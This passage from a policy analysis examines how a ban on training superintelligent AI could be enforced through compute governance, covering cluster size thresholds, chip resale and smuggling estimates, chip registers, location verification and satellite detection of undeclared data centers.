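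A game studio with 60 artists, each using an RTX 4090, has the speed of about 20 H100s in one place. Read literally, the draft would cover the studio, even though it trains no AI. Exempting all gaming cards would be too broad, because it would also exempt a warehouse with 10,000 of them, which would have the speed of 3,300 H100s. A separate limit of a few hundred gaming cards in one place would exempt most studios and still cover the warehouse.

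Bitcoin miners mostly use machines that can do only one kind of calculation and are useless for AI. Other cryptocurrency miners have used gaming cards, and a hall with 1,000 RTX 3080s would come to about 120 H100-equivalents. These cards usually have slow connections, but an owner could rewire them. Power use would be a bad way to tell the two kinds of mine apart. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, so a limit based on electricity alone would cover the whole mining industry.

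The draft covers every supercomputer, whatever its purpose. Many scientific supercomputers use chips that are also good at AI. The American machine Frontier has about 37,000 AMD GPUs, equal in speed to about 14,500 H100s. Japan's Fugaku has no GPUs, but its ordinary processors are together equivalent to about 2,200 H100s. Japanese researchers used part of it to train a language model with 13 billion parameters, which took roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP. That is three times the level at which the draft requires approval, so exempting machines without AI chips would leave a significant gap in coverage. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive inspection of military and intelligence computers.

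Some desktop computers have a large memory that all their processors share. Apple has sold its Mac Studio with up to 512 gigabytes, more than six times as much as an H100, though it has less than a tenth of the speed. One Mac Studio with that much memory can run a model that would not fit on several H100s, and an office could hold more than 160 of these computers without reaching the limit. They would be slow at training, so this matters little for a ban on training alone.

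Whether the ban covers loose chips depends on where they are. A distributor's warehouse full of boxed H200s is a covered cluster, because chips in the same place count even if nobody has plugged them in. Single chips scattered across different cities are not covered. Scher and colleagues worry that someone could assemble these into a secret cluster, so they ask governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales larger than one H100-equivalent. A buyer could avoid this monitoring by buying A100s one at a time. Each counts as a third of an H100, so 51 separate purchases would produce a covered cluster without any sale large enough to be monitored. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip and sale, but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters.

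### What a speed limit leaves out

Memory matters because a chip has to hold a model's parameters and read them repeatedly. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under the export limits, has a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of an H100's, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it faster than an H100 does. An owner could keep 107 H20s below the draft's limit, and together they would have eight times the memory of 16 H100s, making them much better for running large models.

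US regulators have begun to take memory into account. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports of a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They presume denial for chips above either limit. Applicants must also report the chip's memory capacity, the speed of its links to other chips and its peak power use, and an independent laboratory must test samples.

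The links matter because training at scale spreads one model over many chips, which constantly exchange results. The first US rule, in 2022, controlled only chips with both high speed and fast links. Nvidia responded with the H800 for China, which matched the H100's 16-bit speed but had slower links. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those criteria with simpler ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek had H800s by then and later used about 2,000 of them to train its V3 model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what Scher and colleagues would allow. Slower links did not prevent a training run that a ban would be meant to stop, which is a good reason not to exempt chips that have them.

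Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) recognize in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that memory and the links between chips both affect what a cluster can do. They still prefer a limit on operations because they consider the other measures too complicated and variable for a clear trigger, and they would use those only for secondary checks. That division seems sensible for a ban on training, since an owner can tell from the chips' model number and count whether the rule applies.

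A limit based on computing power alone would be a weaker choice if governments also wanted to restrict what existing models do. Scher and colleagues say controls would have to cover inference as well as training if someone had already trained a model that was dangerous to run. A limit for inference should probably include memory, or it would miss clusters of H20s and similar chips.

### Whom a lower limit would reach

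Based on the 2023 estimates of data-center power use, lowering the limit from 10,000 H100s to 100 would raise the number of sites to check from at most about 1,300 to as many as 30,000. Nobody has a comparable count for a limit of 16 H100s. The owners affected at that level would include well-funded university labs, small AI companies and, unless the rules treated gaming cards separately, some design studios.

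Eight H100s fill one standard server and cost about $250,000. If the limit were set at eight, any lab that bought a second server would have to report it. The equivalent limit for gaming cards would be 24 RTX 4090s. If the limit were a single H100, the equivalent would be three RTX 4090s, which together cost less than $5,000 at launch, and inspectors would be dealing with hobbyists in their homes.

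Astral Codex Ten argues that chip regulation need not be oppressive and guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of US industries in regulatory burden. The argument depends on the rules applying to factories, data centers and their corporate customers. It would not hold for a limit of one H100.

Lowering the cluster limit from 100 H100s to 16 lengthens the time an uninspected cluster needs for 10²⁴ FLOP from four months to two years. Halving it to eight adds another two years, but an owner could still exceed the limit on further training of existing models in about five months. Preventing that with a cluster limit alone would mean regulating anyone with five RTX 4090s. It would be better to keep the cluster limit near 16 and record sales of smaller numbers of data-center chips, including single A100s. Sellers could do most of the recording,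 and inspectors would have to visit a small owner only if the owner's purchases began to accumulate.

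## Resale, repair and smuggling of AI chips

Sales records show who first bought an AI chip, but the buyer can resell it, and no public register shows where it goes next. Smugglers have also moved several hundred thousand chips to China in violation of US export law. A ban would have to account for both resale and smuggling, which would probably speed up once governments announced it.

### Where the record of a chip ends

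An H100 made in 2023 might go from Nvidia to a server manufacturer, such as Supermicro or Dell, which installs it in a machine with seven others and sells the machine to a cloud company. Nvidia's and the server manufacturer's records together link the chip to that customer. If the cloud company buys newer machines in 2026 and sells this one to a broker, neither the cloud company nor the broker normally has to tell Nvidia.

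From then on, each holder may know only the previous owner and the next one. *The market behind AI hardware*, by the AI hardware exchange Stoa, describes the ordinary trade as "scattered across DMs and spreadsheets". Stoa wants that business for itself, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

The broker may sell the machine to a refurbisher, who tests it, replaces faulty parts and sometimes sells the chips separately. A register that listed only the server's serial number would no longer show where those chips were. The next owner, perhaps a startup or a small cloud company, might send a failed board to an independent repair shop. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found shops in China that salvage parts from the dead boards of banned GPUs. An owner could honestly report a board as scrap while its processor kept working in another machine, which is one reason a ban would need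 proof of destruction.

When chips are traded legally, the record of where they went usually ends at the first resale. In the largest alleged smuggling cases, the record was misleading from the first delivery because the named buyer passed chips on. Inspectors who followed a new chip from the factory to a data center would still have to check later that it had stayed there.

### Used prices and volumes in 2026

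Old AI chips have kept much more of their value than most used electronics. The table combines prices that Stoa displayed in August 2026 with September figures from the pricing company Silicon Data, reported by MPAK (2026) in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже*.

| Chip | Price on Stoa | Resale value as a share of launch price |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | $9,490 | About 25% |
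| H100 | $25,860 | More than 50% |
| H200 | $33,850 | No figure |
| B200 | $43,860 | 158% |
| GB200 | $67,400 | No figure |

Stoa's prices may be high, at least for the A100. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (April 2026), an article by the hardware dealer Standard Mobile Company, put used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. Silicon Data's 25% would give about the same range. Some of the difference could come from memory size, timing or condition, since Stoa also trades new and refurbished hardware.

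High prices are partly due to a shortage of memory chips. In August, *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told its biggest customers to expect that increase from early 2027 because of memory costs. Nvidia also raised the price of a workstation card to $16,000, which TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000* attributed to the same shortage. A used H100 comes with its memory attached, so expensive memory makes it a better substitute for a new chip. New chips are also scarce, and Nvidia now sells most of its latest ones in complete servers that can cost millions of dollars.

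Rental income gives owners another reason to keep old chips, so a government can't expect them to scrap the chips just because newer models exist. The price of renting an H100 rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour in early September, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. By mid-October, transactions averaged $2.74, though advertised prices were higher, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Even at $2.74, an H100 rented out all year would bring in $24,000 before electricity and other costs, nearly its price on Stoa.

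Nobody has published a reliable count of used chip sales. Compute Exchange, a marketplace that began handling used H100s and A100s in July, says it has had requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), but requests may not lead to sales. Standard Mobile Company, a dealer, values the chips displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion but shows no source. At the prices above, that would buy about 160,000 H100s, or 1.2 million A100s with the speed of about 380,000 H100s. Either would be less than 1% of the 40 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2026. The dealer also describes a market flooded with old chips, which is hard to reconcile with the prices five months later.

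### The largest smuggling cases

US prosecutors have indicted several Supermicro employees and arrested an executive. They allege that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through an intermediary. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The prosecutors specify only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025, but they allege that most of the intermediary's orders went there. Export officials had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment made the case public.

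The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but that Nvidia had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would together be about as fast as 111,000 H100s. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China.

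These cases make up nearly 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of public smuggling allegations for 2024 and 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that courts had not yet ruled on most of them.

Government purchasing records and trade data reveal much smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates security threats using public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, the two findings together come to about 500 chips. C4ADS says its numbers are almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. This kind of search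 can prove that smuggling happens, but it seems to miss nearly all of it.

### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to produce a range. Epoch AI made one estimate from chips leaving legal channels and another from chips on sale in China.

A rough calculation with middle values shows how the first estimate works:

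- Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro shipments reached China. Three-quarters of 141,000 is about 106,000 H100-equivalents.
- It assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. Half of 111,000 is about 55,000.
- The smaller cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000.
- Assuming that the allegations are 80% accurate reduces this to 153,000.
- Assuming that the public has learned of only 25% of smuggling raises it to about 610,000.

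The simulation's median is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. The calculation above would give 1.5 million at 10% and 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI chose 25% partly because authorities detect about that share of tax evasion, so the evidence for the most important input is weak.

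The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI used 38 to 150 dealers, based on journalists' counts, and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. It then added chips that buyers obtain without a dealer, probably about 18% of the total. The median estimate through 2025 is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averaged the two estimates to get its final figure of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 and a third of China's. Averaging also made the range narrower than either original one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several cases appear in both estimates and their errors are therefore not independent.

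Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed its method of counting dealers, so the three estimates only weakly support one another.

### Nvidia's change of position

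Nvidia long denied that smuggling was a serious problem. When banned B300 chips were found in the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public acknowledgment of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

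Huang testified that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang (2026) said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He added that Nvidia had developed technology to help detect smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

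The statement contains no estimate of the volume. Nvidia's earlier description is defensible if it refers to the company's worldwide sales, since 3% is a small share, but it would be a poor guide to the number of chips in China.

### What an announced ban would do to the market

Export restrictions give some idea of how the market would react to a ban. In April 2025, the United States began requiring licenses to export Nvidia's H20 to China. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China over the next three months, nearly $400 million of it through one seller. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall after the United States lifted the restriction in July. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and attributes the increase partly to changes in the export rules.

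*US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that thousands of B300s came up for sale within a week of the US rule of 19 November 2026 on data centers that serve Chinese companies. A company called GPU Mart attributed the surge to the rule. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) still reported Chinese prices of up to $3.4 million per server on 26 November, five to six times the US price. In 2024 and 2025, Chinese prices were about 1.5 to 2 times US prices. One possible explanation for the increase is that Chinese companies expected to lose access to rented chips abroad and tried to buy their own.

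Older chips can become more valuable too. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that A100 servers in China had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 by June, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. If those servers had eight chips each, the price per chip rose from about $3,400 to $10,000.

A ban on superintelligence would affect many more owners. Companies that expected to lose the use of their chips would try to sell them, perhaps to buyers in countries that had not joined, while others would stockpile. Manufacturers would hurry to deliver their orders. If quarterly sales kept growing at their recent rate, they would reach about 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter at the end of 2026. At that pace, manufacturers could ship another 13 million untracked during the 120 days that Scher and colleagues' draft gives countries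 to register their clusters, unless governments stopped or tracked deliveries from the start.

Most of these sales would be legal before the ban took effect. Governments could limit the damage by choosing a reference date before the announcement and requiring everyone who held chips on that date to account for them. They could also suspend exports and large resales on the day they announced the ban. Both measures would work better if the United States and China acted together, since a freeze in only one country would push sales toward the other.

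### The 1986 freeze on machine guns

The United States has tried fixing the size of a registered stock before, with machine guns. Federal law had required owners to register them since 1934. In May 1986, a law barred civilians from owning any machine gun made after it took effect, but let them keep and sell those already registered. In the 39 days between the House of Representatives approving the ban and the law taking effect, manufacturers registered as many guns and conversion parts as they could.

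In 2016, the US government counted about 176,000 machine guns that civilians could still legally buy and sell. The approximate dealer and auction price of a registered M16 rifle rose from $1,000 in 1986 to $4,000 in the mid-1990s, $15,000 in the late 2000s, and $30,000 or more in recent years. Consumer prices roughly tripled over that period, so the real price rose about tenfold.

High prices have probably made the register more reliable. An M16 is worth $30,000 only if it is registered, because nobody can legally buy an unregistered one, so its owner has a strong reason to keep the paperwork in order. Owners of AI chips currently have the opposite incentive, since a B300 server is worth five or six times as much in China as in the United States. They would be more likely to declare their chips if they could still legally use and resell them afterward.

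The comparison has limits. The machine-gun register was 52 years old when the stock was frozen, while a chip register would have to start from nothing. Even the machine-gun register had mistakes, and in 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that it sometimes didn't match dealers' inventories. The markets also differ, because collectors buy machine guns mainly to own them and companies buy chips to earn money from them. A rifle can last for decades, but AI chips wear out within years and lose value as better ones appear, so their prices might rise after a freeze and then fall. A chip ban would have the advantage that nobody can make an H100 in a small workshop, as people can with illegal machine guns.

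### How much the trade adds to the error in a baseline

Inspectors would check later declarations against a baseline, which is an agreed count of chips with their owners and locations. Resale and smuggling make the baseline less accurate about who has the chips and where. They add almost nothing to the already large uncertainty about the world total, because they do not change how many chips exist.

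Epoch AI's range for smuggling implies that between 1.4% and 8% of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025 was smuggled into China. If the same shares apply to today's 40 million H100-equivalents, between 600,000 and 3.2 million are in China without appearing in official data, with a middle estimate of 1.3 million. Authorities have since broken up several large smuggling operations, but the rewards for smuggling have grown, so the share may have changed. These chips probably overlap with the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to be unable to trace, so adding the two figures would probably count some chips twice. Legal resale probably affects another 1% or less, and most of those owners would have little reason to hide their chips.

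The error is much larger for China alone. The middle estimate of smuggling would add nearly 60% to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies officially had at the end of 2025, and the high estimate would more than double that number.

If China joined the ban, many smuggled chips could still be registered. Selling them is not illegal in China, so owners could declare them to their own government without admitting to a crime there. Inspectors could then match serial numbers with foreign sales records and correct both countries' registers. Owners would be less willing to declare their chips if the United States used the declarations to punish past smuggling.

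Without such cooperation, smuggled chips would be a serious problem for a strict ban even if the low estimate is right. Smugglers had probably moved 290,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for about 18,000 clusters at the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

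## Registering the chips that owners declare

A government could build a register from owners' declarations and the sales records of the companies that made and sold the chips. Owners can leave chips out, and sales records usually end at the first resale, so inspectors would have to compare the two and investigate the differences.

### What owners would report

Scher and colleagues put the main duty on governments, which would have 120 days to list the location, type, quantity and available identifiers of the chips in every covered cluster. Governments would also have to list the interconnects, the links that let chips work together, because fast enough links can make separate machines count as one cluster.

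To meet the deadline, a government would need a law requiring owners to report their chips to it well before day 120. The law could also require reports from the company that runs the building and from whoever rents the chips. An owner who wanted to leave a rack out of its report would then have to persuade both of them to leave it out too.

The draft allows 90 days between updates, which is a long gap under a strict training limit. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, about 130 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, so an owner could borrow them from a declared site after one update and return them before the next. Inspectors would need notice of every move and some way to watch the chips between updates. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security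 cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay where they are.

### What makers and sellers would hand over

Chip makers, server builders and distributors already keep sales records for accounting and warranties. Together, these records would link most chips to their first owners.

This works less well for Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own data centers. Their chips made up more than a quarter of the computing power sold up to the end of 2025. If Google supplied both the production records and the declaration, inspectors would be comparing two documents from the same company. They would need outside records, such as those from Broadcom and TSMC, which help make the chips. Memory suppliers could provide another check. An H100 contains five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of this memory, so their deliveries limit how many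 chips anyone could have finished.

Huawei is a harder case, because estimates of its 2025 production differ fourfold and many of the records that could show which is right are in China. American negotiators would probably want access to the factories' production logs before they accepted a Chinese total.

### Matching the records and checking sites

Inspectors would compare the lists by serial number. Each chip would fall into one of four groups:

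| Result of the comparison | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Sold and declared once | Honest declaration, or a chip that has since moved | Check a random sample on site |
| Sold but not declared | Resale, scrapping, lost paperwork or hiding | Question the last known buyer |
| Declared but never sold | Typing error, altered label or secret production | Examine the chip |
| Declared twice | Recent sale or copied number | Visit both places |

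Suppose a cloud company bought 10,000 H100s in 2023 and declares 9,400. Its records show that Nvidia took back 150 faulty ones and that a broker bought 400. The broker names its customers, who declare 380 of the 400. The company says it scrapped the other 50 but has no proof. That leaves 70 chips unexplained, more than four times the threshold for a covered cluster, though everyone involved may be honest. If the same 0.7% were unexplained everywhere, the total would be about 280,000 of the 40 million H100-equivalents that now exist.

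Inspectors would also have to check that declared chips are present, since an owner could declare chips and then move them to a secret site. If 1% of a site's chips are missing, looking for 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, almost regardless of the site's size. A small removal from a large site is much harder to detect. To have the same chance of discovering that 16 chips were missing from a site with 100,000, inspectors would need to look for about 17,000, which is why cameras and electronic checks would matter at the biggest sites.

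The visits would also need to be unpredictable. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) makes this point about a pending US bill, which would let officials rely on "periodic" audits. With enough warning, an owner could bring in chips from another site to replace missing ones.

### The chip balance

Once the lists exist, inspectors can draw up a balance:

Chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips proved destroyed − chips declared

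They should do this separately for each model, because serial numbers belong to physical chips, and convert the result to H100-equivalents afterward.

Plan A, a proposal for a managed slowdown, expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of chips. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 300,000 would go undetected. Each can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so if someone networked them all, they would perform 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the prohibited level in Scher and colleagues' draft, in about an hour, and 10²⁷ FLOP in under six weeks. The same share of the present stock would be 600,000, which would halve both times.

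No single owner is likely to control all the missing chips. But even if they were split among a thousand owners with 300 each, every owner could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks, though reaching 10²⁷ would take about a century. A register that misses 1.5% of chips could therefore be good enough for a ban with a limit of 10²⁷, if the missing chips were scattered, but far too incomplete for the draft's limit of 10²⁴.

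The balance is also less certain than any of the numbers in it. The errors below are invented, but they are optimistic for a first register:

| | H100-equivalents | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20.2 million | 1%, or 202,000 |
| Proved destroyed | 0.3 million | 5%, or 15,000 |
| Declared | 19.6 million | 0.5%, or 98,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 0.3 million | 225,000 |

If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 225,000. If they are all in the same direction, they add up to 315,000, which is more than the gap. Inspectors could not then tell from the totals whether anyone was hiding chips. With production figures as uncertain as Epoch AI's, which may be off by a third or more, the calculation would be useless.

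Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with what they call "material unaccounted for". In 2003, Japan disclosed that its accounts for the Tokai reprocessing plant were short by 206 kilograms of plutonium over 25 years, about 3% of the total and enough for some 25 bombs. Japan attributed most of the shortfall to measurement errors and plutonium lost in waste. Chips are easier to account for because they come in numbered units. If makers supply complete lists of serial numbers, inspectors can identify each missing chip and question its last known buyer, instead of subtracting one estimate from another.

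### Serial numbers and cryptographic identities

Nvidia prints a serial number on each data-center GPU board and also stores it electronically, so an owner can collect thousands of serial numbers with a simple program. The number identifies the board, so it stops matching the processor if a repair shop moves the processor to another board. An owner could also easily report a false number by copying one from an old invoice or altering the program that reports it. A matching number is good evidence only if an inspector has seen the board, and even then the label could be false.

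A cryptographic identity is harder to fake. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and publishes a matching public key. To check the chip, an inspector's computer sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the computer verifies the signature with the public key. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old answer. A correct answer proves that a device with that key is switched on, but not what building it is in, how many others are beside it or what it is computing. Chips in boxes cannot be checked this way because they have no power.

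These checks are available for only some of the chips already sold. *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, by the cloud software company Saturn Cloud, describes Nvidia's monitoring service for its data-center chips. The service can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but its cryptographic checks work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips made up 4 million of the 7 million that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. For Hopper and older chips, inspectors would depend on serial numbers and visits, at least at first.

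### Checking location from a distance

A remote location check times how long a chip takes to answer a server whose position is known. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within one millisecond, the chip can be no more than 100 kilometers away. Tests from several servers narrow the area further. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip look farther away but cannot make it arrive early. Scher and Thiergart warn of a weakness, which is that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, for example by putting a copy of the key in a device close to the server.

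Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, which is mostly what export officials want to know, but it is too imprecise for a register. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,200 square miles, and in northern Virginia it could include over a hundred data centers.

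Owners could start using some of this technology without changing their hardware. Fleet Intelligence is a program on the host computer that sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. It was optional at launch, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), Bloomberg called the wider overhaul a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

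The tool covers a little over 100,000 GPUs so far, less than 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025. Nvidia has sold many more since. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. An owner could also hide a few servers by not installing the program on them. Inspectors would know which site to visit if a declared chip stopped responding, but they would learn nothing about a chip that had never been enrolled.

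Scher and Thiergart discuss attaching a second, secure processor to existing chips. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, before fitting it. That would be too late for a register due in 120 days, but it could make later updates to the register more reliable.

### Chip-tracking law in late 2026

As of 4 December 2026, the United States had no law in force requiring owners to register AI chips or verify their location, but Congress was close to passing one for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking the location of exported advanced AI chips or for checking inventories of them. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the annual defense bill,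 which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The bill lets officials choose among inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking.

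Rehman, who is not a lawyer, read the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements, compared with 180 days in the original. Companies would have to report any signs of tampering and any chip that they could not confirm had stayed out of prohibited countries. The department would also be allowed, but not required, to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman thinks it should, partly because the record could later help verify a treaty.

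Even with that record, the law would be a poor substitute for a register. In the committee's version, the security requirement applies when a company exports a chip or transfers it to or within a foreign country. It would miss chips that stay in the United States, where 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up, and chips already abroad that nobody moves or sells. A joint register would also need records that both countries could check, and China is unlikely to regard an American enforcement system as neutral. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to this bill and two others.

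### Secrecy, military sites and the risk of attack

Companies would have commercial reasons to object. A list of a developer's chips and interconnects would help a competitor guess how large its next model could be, and a cloud company's list would reveal its customers. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, but they consider an unchecked AI race worse. The register would not need to contain code, training data or model parameters. Much of the information about the largest sites is already public, since Epoch AI lists 37 of them with estimates of their computing power. Smaller companies and their customers would have more to lose from a leak.

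Chip makers also worry about security. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use such features, Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The objection is weaker against a location check, which does not let anyone switch a chip off. It would apply more strongly to Foster's next proposal, which Newsroom America describes as a license that an advanced GPU would need in order to operate.

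Armed forces and intelligence agencies will not want foreigners to know where their computers are. But if their chips were completely exempt, a government could explain any missing chips by calling them military. Exempting just 1% of the present stock would exclude 400,000 H100-equivalents. A better compromise would be to declare the number and type of military chips but restrict access to the details. For example, governments could seal each entry cryptographically by handing over a code computed from it. The code would reveal nothing about the entry's contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. Inspectors could later pick entries at random and ask to see the originals. Until then, however, they could not compare the serial numbers with sales records or notice if the same chip appeared twice.

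Rivals have agreed to share such information before. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their nuclear missiles and bombers every six months, including where each one was based and its unique identifier, and kept much of it from the public. The exchange lasted from 2011 until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which shows that one side can end this kind of disclosure when relations worsen.

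A register would also help thieves, saboteurs and hostile governments. Some governments may fear that the other parties would use it to choose targets, especially since Scher and colleagues' proposal would allow the coalition to disrupt forbidden AI projects if necessary. Secrecy would do little to protect the largest data centers, which are easy to see from satellites, but it could protect a university or small company with a few dozen valuable chips. Each country could keep the addresses of small sites in its own register, give the other parties a sealed copy, and reveal an address only when inspectors selected that site for a visit.

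## Finding the chips that are not declared

Even a good register would leave some chips unaccounted for, perhaps several hundred thousand H100-equivalents worldwide. To find out whether anyone is secretly using them, inspectors can look for the heat and electricity use of a working cluster, the purchases needed to build it, and the people who know about it.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. A cluster of 10,000 would need years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only about a day to reach 10²⁴, so satellite images might be nearly enough to enforce the higher limit but would be far from enough to enforce the lower one.

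### Buildings and cooling

A data center turns almost all its electricity into heat, and much of the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 megawatts. At that scale, owners normally use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building needs only about 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a small building rarely has such large cooling equipment. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

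A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units of the kind that 43% of US commercial buildings have. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but the pictures show the same equipment, and a government can close its airspace.

The figure of 10,000 depends mainly on Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show how often it misses small ones, since a program that could find half of them would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere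 in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Finding an unknown site in a whole country is harder than recognizing one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends publicly available images for tracking construction but calls them poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. The images are also useful for checking companies' claims. In April 2025, for example, the company building a data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

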